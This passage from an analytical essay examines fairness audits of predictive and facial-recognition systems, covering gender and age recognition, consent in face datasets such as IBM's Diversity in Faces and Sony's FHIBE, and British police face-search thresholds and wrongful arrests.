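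*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines a narrower class of systems, those that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future. Someone then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and chose eight systems for closer study, including a tool for deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment, another for setting loan terms, and COMPAS. They checked each system for seven flaws.

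One of those flaws is that predicting what will happen does not determine what to do about it, so even a perfectly accurate system can do harm. If a court correctly predicts that a defendant will miss a hearing, it could jail the defendant or help them get there. The decision can also change the outcome. A court may set higher bail because it expects someone to reoffend, but research cited on the project's website suggests that higher bail can make reoffending more likely. In a milder example from Narayanan, two students are equally likely to leave college, one because of poor grades and the other to start a company with investors' money. Academic counselling would probably help only the first, although the prediction was right about both.

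In the rest of their critique, Wang and colleagues mostly argue that systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their sellers claim, because developers choose a poor stand-in for what they care about, train the software on people unlike those it will assess, or overestimate how predictable human lives are. They deliberately set aside objections to the institutions themselves, such as calls to overhaul criminal justice, because the officials who choose the software can easily dismiss such objections as beyond their control. Their paper therefore supports the case for looking beyond group comparisons, but it does not show that an accurate and efficient system would be wrong to use.

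The strength of their evidence varies. They looked for seven flaws in each of eight systems, and for 34 of the 56 combinations they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. They had concrete evidence of six flaws each in COMPAS and the child-maltreatment tool, but of none in a life-insurance program. They attribute much of the missing evidence to developers who disclose little about their products. They may be right, but missing evidence cannot show that a flaw is present. It does support their proposal that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, rather than critics having to prove that it does harm.

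### Whether auditors can examine a purpose

Defenders of auditing can reply that auditors are free to ask what a system is for and whether anyone should use it. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions that developers should answer before they deploy a predictive system. They say a system needs a stronger justification when a government uses it, when the people affected cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, or when it imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A court that jails people on the basis of a prediction needs much more justification than a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements.

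Evidence can help even with questions that seem to be purely about values. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various amounts of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that, by their own valuations, a court could justify detaining only someone who posed an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk-assessment tool could identify such people. Their method doesn't depend on differences between racial groups, so the conclusion would apply to COMPAS even if the tool's error rates were equal across groups. As Narayanan acknowledges, researchers using other methods could reach a different result, but they would at least be disagreeing about whether to detain people.

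A harder objection is that auditors have no special authority to decide what a government or company should aim for. Knowing how to measure error rates does not make someone an expert in the ethics of punishment. Narayanan argues that disputes about values belong in democratic politics, and that scholars who try to settle them with a definition of fairness will meet fierce resistance from a public that never agreed to it. This seems right about the final decision, but auditors can investigate many of the facts it depends on, including whether the organisation has stated its purpose, whether the system serves that purpose, what alternatives the organisation considered and whether people can successfully appeal.

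Asking the public does not remove the difficulty either, if the organisation controls what it asks. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the mulching satire with Keyes and Hutson again as co-authors, targets this kind of consultation. It parodies research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make language models reflect the different values that people hold. In the satire, a company surveys 32 communities about whom they would like to mulch, then adjusts its model until it selects women, immigrants, dissidents and others at close to the rate each community prefers. It discards complaints and replaces them with computer-generated answers. A community may choose between "Dignity-First" and "Family-Friendly" mulching, but the company does not want anyone to choose no mulching at all.

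The authors say in a note that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough, but that they do not think all work on alignment is evil. The sequel also argues that the first system's designers could not have made it acceptable by replacing their own idea of fairness with the community's, because a majority can approve of harming a minority. Consultation protects the people at risk only if they take part and can refuse.

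### Software that guesses gender

The purpose of automatic gender recognition, the technology audited in *Gender Shades*, is in dispute. In *The Misgendering Machines*, published the same year as the audit, Keyes (2018) asked what the technology's developers took gender to be.

Keyes reviewed 58 research papers from seven leading journals and conferences on pattern recognition to see how often researchers assumed that there are only two genders, that a person's gender cannot change, and that it is visible in the body. Vice reported that the researchers followed a two-gender model more than 90% of the time and treated gender as unchangeable more than 70% of the time. In papers about gender recognition, they treated gender as purely physical more than 80% of the time. These figures describe what researchers assumed, not how well commercial products work.

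In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined ten commercial services and ran five of them on 2,450 faces from Instagram, using the gender labels people had given themselves. The face-analysis services consistently did worse on transgender people, and none could classify non-binary genders.

Better training data might reduce the errors on transgender men and women, as it apparently did for darker-skinned women. It cannot help non-binary people as long as the software has only two answers, because both are wrong. Adding a third answer would not help much either, because non-binary people do not share a particular appearance. The correct answer depends on how they understand themselves, which a photograph may not show.

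For software that classifies people by gender, the meaning of accuracy depends on which answer the developer counts as correct. If the correct answer is the sex a person was assigned at birth, greater accuracy would make the software better at exposing transgender people who have not told others they are transgender. If it is the gender people give when asked, the software predicts something they could have stated themselves.

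When facial recognition software misjudges someone's gender, the harm depends on where it is used. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes ticket machines in Berlin that used it to give women a discount for International Women's Day. A woman mistaken for a man would have lost a few euros and perhaps felt insulted. Keyes found that researchers had also proposed using the software to trigger an alarm when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom or changing room. The same mistake there could lead to a confrontation with security guards. An auditor who measured only error rates would give the software the same score in both places.

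The misclassification is well documented, but the harm in changing rooms is still a prediction. In 2018 Keyes found some early use of the technology for shopping recommendations and customer statistics, but many other commercial applications were little more than prototypes. Defenders could reasonably say that a shop does less harm by counting male and female visitors, without acting on any individual result, than by using the technology to control who may enter. Keyes objects that such statistics leave transgender people out of the information that designers and researchers rely on.

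For many uses there are simpler alternatives. The Berlin machines could have asked passengers whether they were women, and the occasional false answer would have cost the transport company very little. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that Scheuerman and his co-authors would like companies to drop gender from software that describes pictures and use specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". It also reports that two systems had disagreed about the gender of Scheuerman, who is a man.

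Microsoft's near-perfect gender score on CelebSET did not address any of these objections, which makes its 2022 decision to stop offering gender and emotion inference easier to understand.

Unlike mulching, gender recognition mainly harms a minority, so a fairness audit can reveal part of the problem if it includes transgender people, as Scheuerman and colleagues' did. The auditor must then decide whether to recommend more training data or an end to the practice, and the size of the gap in accuracy does not determine which.

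### Software that guesses age

Websites now use similar software to estimate visitors' ages and keep children away from material for adults. Microsoft withdrew its age-estimation tool along with the gender classifier, but the two tasks raise different problems. A person's date of birth determines their age, so an auditor can measure exactly how far off an estimate is. Asking visitors their age is also less useful than asking their gender, because a child who wants to get in has a reason to lie. The website could demand an identity document instead, but that would reveal the visitor's name and shut out adults who have no document. Estimating age from a face may therefore intrude less, if the company deletes the picture and uses it for nothing else.

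Comparing groups would be valuable here. Suppose a website admits anyone whose estimated age is at least 18. If the software overestimates girls' ages by three years, it will let in many 15-year-old girls. If it underestimates the ages of women from some ethnic group, more of them will have to produce documents that other women can keep private. Reducing these errors would directly reduce the harm. The large age gaps in the CelebSET test make such errors a real possibility, but that benchmark included too few children to show how well a check would work at age 18.

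Even if the errors were the same for every group, the website would still have to choose an age cutoff. It could keep out more children by requiring an estimated age of 25, but it would then turn away many adults in their early twenties or ask them for documents. An auditor can estimate how many people each rule would affect, but someone still has to decide how much inconvenience to adults is acceptable for each child kept out, and whether adults should have to show their faces to see lawful material at all.

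Logan-Nolan Industries also used age estimation, to find people over 60. If its software were equally accurate for every group, an auditor who tested only that component would have no reason to rate it lower than software that a website uses to protect children.

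## Collecting faces to make tests and products representative

To test how well age-estimation software judges 15-year-old girls, an auditor needs photographs of them, and most benchmarks contain very few. The same problem arises with any group that is scarce in existing collections. Once an audit shows that a product fails such a group, the company also has a reason to want more pictures of that group to train the next version.

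Researchers at IBM followed this reasoning after *Gender Shades*. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) compared eight collections of face photographs and found that more than 80% of the faces in six of them were lighter-skinned. They concluded that the main problem was how companies trained face recognition, not the technology itself. *Gender Shades* had not established a cause, but this diagnosis was plausible and suggested a remedy that did not require anyone to give up the product.

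### What a balanced sample takes from a small group

If an auditor randomly draws n of the N pictures a source holds of a group, each picture has an n/N chance of ending up in the benchmark. So if the source holds k times as many pictures of one group as of another, and the auditor draws the same number from both, a picture from the group with fewer pictures is k times as likely to be chosen.

The table shows how equal random draws would have affected CelebSET, the celebrity benchmark from *Saving Face*, and includes a much larger benchmark for comparison.

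| | Labelled White | Labelled Black |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the source | 338,896 | 29,613 |
| Chance of selection if the auditor draws 800 from each group | 0.24% | 2.70% |
| Chance of selection if the auditor draws 20,000 from each group | 5.9% | 67.5% |

In both cases, a picture of a Black person is about 11.4 times as likely to be selected. For the larger benchmark, the auditor would use two-thirds of the source's pictures of Black people.

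Raji and colleagues did not show how they arrived at their factor of two. They did not draw at random, so neither that factor nor the figure of 11.4 describes exactly what happened. They picked pictures by hand, and only of the most photographed celebrities in each group, so no one else in the source could be selected. The factor of two may compare only the celebrities they chose. If the Black celebrities had half as many pictures each as the White ones, each of their pictures would have been twice as likely to be picked. The figure of 11.4 is a better guide to how unequal the chances of selection generally have to be to get a balanced sample from a source this skewed.

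An auditor could equalise the chances by keeping the 800 pictures of Black people and using about 9,200 pictures of White people. This would expose more White people to whatever risk the benchmark carries, without making any Black person safer. The ratio measures how unequally an audit distributes a risk. The size of that risk depends on what people can do with the pictures.

Another dataset, *FairFace* (2019), corrected for a skewed source. It labelled 7,125 randomly chosen faces from a huge collection of photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and used the labels to estimate the racial mix of the pictures from each country. It then adjusted the number of pictures taken from each country so that White faces would not dominate.

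### IBM's million faces

IBM drew on the same collection of 100 million Flickr photographs for its own dataset, also called Diversity in Faces. Merler and colleagues kept colour pictures that showed a reasonably large, sharp face from the front and were still online under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work free of charge. About 970,000 faces remained. Software located 68 points on each face and used them to measure features such as the width of the nose and the distance between the eyes. It also estimated skin colour, age and gender.

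Merler and colleagues did not correct for the kinds of people who use Flickr, and acknowledged that the result was not balanced. They also wrote that the model they used to estimate age was unlikely to be fair. IBM had measured nearly a million faces to promote diversity, but the collection itself was not diverse. The team defended the dataset as a basis for working out how to measure diversity.

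Merler and colleagues wanted the dataset to help developers build fairer systems and to help researchers judge how well a collection covers the range of human faces. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists one study that used the dataset to train a fairer model and another that used it to evaluate fairness.

The people in the pictures had not agreed to either use. A Creative Commons licence comes from the copyright owner, usually the photographer, and does not show that the person pictured consented. Harvey recounts in *Creative Commons Biometrics* that the film-maker Brett Gaylor found his honeymoon photographs in the dataset and made a film about it.

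In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the face-recognition company FaceFirst over the dataset. They sued under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of a person's face. IBM argued that the law exempts photographs, but a judge rejected this and let most of the claims proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*.

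The plaintiffs later agreed with IBM and FaceFirst to end those cases, and judges dismissed the cases against Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Microsoft and Amazon had argued that the Illinois law does not apply outside the state. Both had downloaded the dataset to see whether it would make their products' training data more diverse, but decided against using it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). The plaintiffs amended their case against Google, which settled in 2025, as Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports.

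The lawsuits ended without a ruling that any of the companies had broken the law. IBM's use of people's faces without their consent is well documented, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone used the dataset to identify or harm a particular person.

### Face scans in Atlanta

In 2019, Google instead paid people for scans of their faces while developing a feature that would let owners unlock its Pixel 4 phone by looking at it. It hired contractors through the staffing agency Randstad to collect the scans. Two Google executives told colleagues that the aim was a "fair and secure feature that works across different skin tones and face shapes", according to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People*.

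Former contractors said they had been told to look for people with darker skin who would be tempted by a $5 gift card, including students and homeless people. One said that supervisors favoured homeless people because they were the least likely to talk to the media. Contractors also said they had called the scan a "selfie game" or a survey and hurried people into signing consent forms they had not read. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) collects these accounts. Most of the contractors did not give their names, so the exact instructions remain uncertain. Google suspended the programme after the city of Atlanta asked for an explanation.

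Google collected the scans to develop a product, not for an independent audit. Its stated aim would fit either training the software or testing it before release. If the contractors' accounts are accurate, the deception wronged the people they scanned, whatever Google did with the pictures. Those people were also unlikely to benefit, since few homeless people would buy the phone.

### Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk

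In 2018, Zimbabwe's government agreed to give CloudWalk, a face-recognition company from Guangzhou, China, access to a database of millions of citizens' faces in return for technology. According to Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database*, the company's chief executive said that software for Black faces differed considerably from software for Asian faces in how it handled bones, features and colour, and that developing it would require enough data.

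CloudWalk wanted the data for training, and no audit was involved. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* places the agreement alongside Buolamwini and Gebru's findings about darker-skinned faces, but does not show that their audit prompted the agreement. A company hoping to sell face recognition in Africa would have needed such data anyway.

How much data CloudWalk received is also unclear. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reports that, a few months into the agreement, the company was still training on pictures it had collected itself while it waited for the government's database. The headline of a later Biometric Update article, *CloudWalk has Zimbabweans face biometrics but trust in voter roll still lacking*, says that the company has the data. The article also repeats a warning from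 the media organisation Global Voices that the authorities could use the database to find political dissidents. That would be a graver harm than an unpaid contribution to a company's product, but it remains a prediction.

### The case against being recognised

Some critics think Black people should not want face recognition to work better on them. Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, sympathises with Buolamwini, who had to wear a white mask for face-detection software to register her. But Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, asks who would gain from software that could reliably identify Black people. About half of American adults were already in a police face-recognition database, and police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein argues that as long as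 the police control such systems, better recognition will mostly make it easier to watch Black people, and that being hard to recognise may give them a temporary advantage.

Zoé Samudzi made a similar case in 2019, in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. Her most telling example comes from photography. Film makers had long calibrated colour film for light skin. Polaroid then sold a camera with a flash 42% stronger, enough to make up for the extra light that darker skin absorbs, though the company may have been trying to win customers who photographed chocolate and dark furniture. South Africa's apartheid government used the camera for the passbooks that controlled where Black people could go, turning the correction of a real bias against the people it had affected.

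The usual reply is that poor recognition leads the police to arrest innocent Black people. This is a serious objection. Software that fails to detect a face lets that person escape notice, which is the advantage Hassein has in mind. But software that is bad at telling Black people apart can also produce false positives, in which it confuses one face with another and an innocent person may be blamed for someone else's crime.

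Samudzi answers that American prisons exist to supply cheap labour more than to punish the right people, so fewer mistaken matches would change little. Readers who do not share that view of prisons have no reason to accept her answer, but a weaker version of her argument does not depend on that view. Suppose police run ten searches a year against the photographs of 1,000 innocent Black residents, and the software wrongly flags 1% of them each time, producing 100 false positives a year. A version with an error rate of 0.1% would produce only ten. But if the police came to trust it and ran 100 searches a year, there would be 100 false positives again. They would also correctly identify many more people, including protesters if they used the software as Baltimore's police did.

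Whether better software reduces harm therefore depends on how much more the police use it and for what. Neither Hassein nor Samudzi offers evidence that improvements lead to more searches, though it would not be surprising if they did. Hassein's proposal, to ban police use of the technology, would prevent both the surveillance and the mistaken arrests. The activist Malkia Cyril took a similar position on Google's scans. In a statement quoted in MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*, Cyril accepted that the software misidentifies Black and brown people more often, but said that greater accuracy should not be the goal.

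The argument is weaker for face unlock on a phone, since the owner chooses to use the feature and is worse off when it fails. But the argument applies to audits as well as to training data. Adding Black faces to a benchmark does not directly improve any software, but *Gender Shades* showed that companies may fix the faults a benchmark exposes.

### A benchmark built on consent

Sony's research division has tried to collect faces without the faults of the earlier datasets. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults in 81 countries and territories. Everyone pictured signed a consent form, except bystanders, whom the team painted out. The subjects described their own ancestry, age and pronouns, and the median payment was 12 times the local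 minimum wage for the time involved. Subjects can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money.

Under the terms in the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), users may test systems with the pictures but may not train on them, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. They also may not try to identify anyone. If someone withdraws, Sony tells all users to delete the old version of the dataset, but it cannot undo software or publications already based on the pictures.

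The terms also forbid using FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement. This partly meets Hassein's objection, since police suppliers are not allowed to use the benchmark to find and fix faults in their products. But it also prevents testers from using the benchmark to check whether a police system is likely to lead to mistaken arrests. They must find other faces, as testers for the British police did by recruiting consenting volunteers.

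Collecting pictures with consent was expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and about $450,000 more for checking, legal services and a data platform, not counting the work of 25 of its own staff. It discarded nearly two-thirds of the pictures, including 5,855 with faulty consent or copyright forms, so each one it kept cost about $30 to collect, or $74 with the other costs included. At $30 each, a collection as large as IBM's would cost about $29 million. FHIBE gives auditors an alternative to pictures taken without permission, but it is too small for developers' training needs. Xiang has made the same point, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*.

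Paying people also attracted fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 pictures because they suspected that the sender was not the person shown. They then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14 online. Some of the 14 may have posted their own photographs, but if the rate is typical, several dozen similar cases probably remain. The companies that gathered the pictures had offered more for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, which gave cheats a reason to send in pictures of those groups.

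The people in FHIBE are not a cross-section of the world either. About 45% of the pictures come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and more than 70% come from lower-middle-income countries. Sony excluded residents of Illinois, Texas, California and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason, but Illinois's biometric privacy law had already led to the suits over IBM's dataset. Strong legal protection may keep people out of a benchmark that could reveal how badly software works for them. The pictures are also easier than those taken from the web, with people closer to the camera and nearer the centre, and many systems scored better on them. A good score on FHIBE may overstate how well a system works elsewhere.

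The benchmark's detailed labels can still help developers avoid some further collection. Three face-matching systems were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced the difference to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could respond by making the software less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces.

### The risk in recording who people are

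Even with consent, an auditor who compares groups has to know which group each person belongs to. IBM used software to estimate people's gender, which can misclassify them. Sony asked people to describe themselves, which is more accurate but creates a record that could harm them if the wrong people saw it. Partly because of this risk, Sony published pronouns rather than gender identity. It also released information on disability and pregnancy only as totals. Hutiri and Hoag note that in some places a person's pronouns could still expose them to discrimination.

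McKane Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve examine such risks more generally in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022). Individuals may lose their privacy, be put in the wrong category or have their data used for something they did not expect. Organisations may also harm whole communities by expanding surveillance in the name of fairness or treating a crude category as a true account of what it means to belong to a group. The paper mostly argues that these harms could happen and does not measure how often they do, but the Atlanta scans would be an example if the contractors' accounts are right.

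Andrus and Villeneuve also warn that communities may lose the power to decide for themselves what counts as unfair treatment. Individual consent does not restore that power. The people pictured in FHIBE could refuse to take part and can still withdraw, but Sony decided which systems anyone may test on their faces.

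## Tests of face search by the British police

Amazon's strongest objection to the audits of its software was that they measured gender classification, while police use face matching. In Britain, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, paid a laboratory to test face matching. Police chiefs learned from early results that the software being tested made more mistakes with some groups than with others. They changed a setting to correct the problem but changed it back after about a month, and the public heard nothing about it for more than a year.

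### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

Suppose a camera films someone breaking into a shop. An officer sends a still from the film to a colleague trained to use the face search system, who submits it as the probe (the picture of the unknown person). Software from the German company Cognitec compares the probe with the stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. It then lists the photographs that score highest, leaving out any that score below a set minimum, called the match threshold. If the trained user thinks one of the faces belongs to the burglar, the investigating officer compares the pictures again. Police are supposed to treat a match only as a lead and look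 for other evidence before they act on it.

According to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament from the Home Office, one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces.

The software can fail to list the right person, or it can list the wrong one. Testers measure these errors with two rates:

- True positive identification rate = searches that list the right person ÷ all searches for people who are in the database
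- False positive identification rate = searches that list anyone at all ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

A higher threshold lowers both rates, so police who want fewer false matches must accept that the software will miss more of the people they are looking for. A false positive endangers someone in the database who resembles the person in the probe and is usually of the same ethnic group and sex.

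### The laboratory's results

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers from police cadet groups and from agencies that supply actors and extras. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, divided equally between White, Asian and Black people and between women and men. In 3,513 searches the database also contained a picture of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

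With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it then always lists somebody, so every search for a person not in the database gives a false match. The table shows the results at five thresholds, in percentages.

| Threshold | Right person found (all groups) | False positives: White | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black | False positives: Black women |
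|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

Suppose police ran 10,000 searches for people from each group, none of whom was in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software would list an innocent person in about 4 searches for White people, 400 for Asian people and 550 for Black people. In 10,000 searches for Black women it would do so about 990 times, compared with 40 times for Black men. Almost all the false matches among Black volunteers therefore came from searches for women.

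At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones. It is not obvious whom this gap disadvantages, because the software is more likely to miss a Black suspect, which is worse for that suspect's victims and for anyone the police investigate instead.

The existence of the gap in false positives is more certain than its size. The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if the software had made false matches for just one of the 168 White volunteers. A second such volunteer could have doubled the rate. Statements that the software wrongly matches Black women a hundred times as often as White women are therefore too precise. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. But even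 5% is far above the White rate, and the laboratory calculated that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between White volunteers and the others less than once in a thousand tests.

The test is a poor guide to how many errors police searches produce, because the volunteers' pictures were sharp and well framed, whereas police often have only a blurred still from a security camera. The laboratory warns that picture quality can change the scores, so police may need to adjust the threshold to the kind of picture they have.

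The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, which gives each search more chances to turn up a lookalike. If every stored face had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.04% in the test would become about 4% in the full database. This calculation only illustrates the effect of size, because the chances are not independent for real faces and the full database does not contain equal numbers from each group. The test is better evidence of how the groups compare than of how often police get a wrong name.

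### The threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered

The Home Office received draft results in March 2024, according to another written answer, its *Police* (2026). The best account of what followed is *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, who saw documents from the police chiefs' council. They report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

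Forces then complained that they were getting too few leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, forces described face search as "a once effective tactic" that now gave results "of limited benefit". The council reversed its order the month after giving it.

Whether the higher threshold was a mistake depends on how many of the lost leads were correct, which cannot be worked out from the two percentages. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive and only about 7% of the correct identifications. If the same held for police searches, no more than about four of the 42 leads lost in every 100 searches would have been correct, and the forces were mostly complaining about the loss of bad leads. But a correct match from a blurred picture tends to get a lower score, so the change may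 have removed many good leads too. To find out, someone would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many were correct.

A compromise seems to have been possible, based on the laboratory's figures. At a threshold of 0.85, the software still found the right person in 97.4% of searches, and the false positive rate for Black volunteers was about a ninth of the rate at 0.80. It is again uncertain whether this would hold for police pictures.

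The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in force. But the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. This suggests that the police setting is about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. If so, the "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office says the problem arises includes ordinary police searches.

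The public learned of the bias when the Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had heard of it only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" because the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

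Police chiefs had to weigh missing suspects against listing innocent people, and they were deciding on behalf of the forces that wanted the leads. People who might be listed could not object because they did not know about the choice.

### Whether human checks catch the errors

The Home Office's main defence is that people, rather than the software, make every decision. A trained user and an investigating officer must both look at a possible match and find supporting evidence before they act. Police reissued their training and guidance after the test.

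This is a serious argument for a low threshold. An officer can reject a wrong face in seconds but cannot recover a correct one that the software never listed, and some of the people police are looking for are dangerous. The argument works only if officers reject the wrong faces. The laboratory did not test whether they do, and they may well find it hard, because the software selects the faces that look most like the suspect.

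The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the question, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises their findings from The Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little checking before they acted. In a small number of cases, officers' reliance on a match led to "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also found that users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

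Police ran 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), in which CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarizes the inspection. Officers therefore had to judge the results of about 216,000 searches. These figures do not show how many of the matches were correct.

What the critics feared has happened to at least one person. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* records that on 8 January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, for a burglary about 100 miles from where he was at the time. The journalists Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a search of the national database had matched him with a man on film who, Choudhury said,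 looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Officers handcuffed him at home and held him for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force has also denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that its officers relied on their own visual comparison. That comparison was supposed to prevent such an arrest. One case cannot show that bias in the software caused the arrest, since any face search will sometimes pick the wrong person. Wilding and Booth do not give the similarity score, which might show whether the threshold that police chiefs abandoned in 2024 would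 have kept Choudhury off the list.

In another case the human reviewer made matters worse. South Wales Police used its own facial recognition technology to search for a suspected stalker. The software ranked a Black man 32nd among the possible matches, with a score of 37.3%, when 70% counted as reasonable. The operator picked him out anyway and officers arrested him, according to One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*. The force settled his claim. If it had strictly applied the 70% threshold, the operator could not have selected him.

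These arrests are documented harms, but their number is unknown. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had told the police chiefs' council of no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because the inspectors found that police do not always record their use of the technology. Someone whom officers question and release may never learn that a face search was the reason.

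### The replacement software

The Home Office's other defence is that it has bought a better algorithm from the company Idemia. The department's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test of this algorithm says that police can choose settings that give accurate searches with no significant difference between groups. In December 2025 the department expected to begin trials early in 2026, but the algorithm is still not in general use. On 4 November 2026, the department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that it would be available for forces to roll out "from next year".

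That announcement also calls the new algorithm "without bias", which is a stronger claim than the laboratory's result supports. A test can find no significant difference at some settings even though there are large differences at others. The old software produced no false positives for any group at 0.90, and the differences at 0.85 were too small to be statistically significant. Police stopped using a setting that removed most of the bias. If the new algorithm finds more of the right people at its fair settings, police may lose fewer useful leads by keeping to those settings, but the Home Office says that they can consider changing them as "a matter of operational policy". Forces that want more leads could again ask for a lower threshold.

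### Who appears in the searches

Even with equal error rates, the risk of a false match would differ between groups, because the people police search for are not a cross-section of the population. The National Physical Laboratory estimated which groups the top false matches would come from if the people in the probes resembled the general population, and if they resembled the people police arrest. The figures below are percentages at a threshold of 0.70, with women and men combined.

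| Group | Share of population | Share of arrests | Share of false matches if searches follow population | Share of false matches if searches follow arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82 | 82 | 49 | 43 |
| Asian | 9 | 8 | 32 | 31 |
| Black | 4 | 10 | 20 | 25 |

The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the software does. This is true for sex. Men receive about 36% of the false matches if the mix matches the population and 72% if it matches arrests, because police arrest far more men than women. For race, the software has the larger effect at this threshold. It raises Black people's share of false matches from 4% to 20%, and the mix of people arrested raises it further to 25%. If the software were equally accurate for every race, Black people would still receive roughly 10% of the false matches, in line with their share of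 arrests, although they make up 4% of the population.

A person's photograph also has to be in the database for the software to match it. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Anyone in those photographs runs a risk they should not face, whatever the error rate for their group.

Police in South Wales also use a phone to photograph people they have stopped and check their faces against a database. In 2025, ethnic minority people were 24% of those checked and about 7% of the local population, according to Guardian figures cited in Bot Mutiny. An accuracy test could not detect this difference, because officers choose whom to photograph before the software runs. The gap is wide enough to need an explanation, but the figures do not show why officers chose as they did. Residents are also an imperfect comparison, since officers may work mostly in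 city centres, where more ethnic minority people live or spend time.

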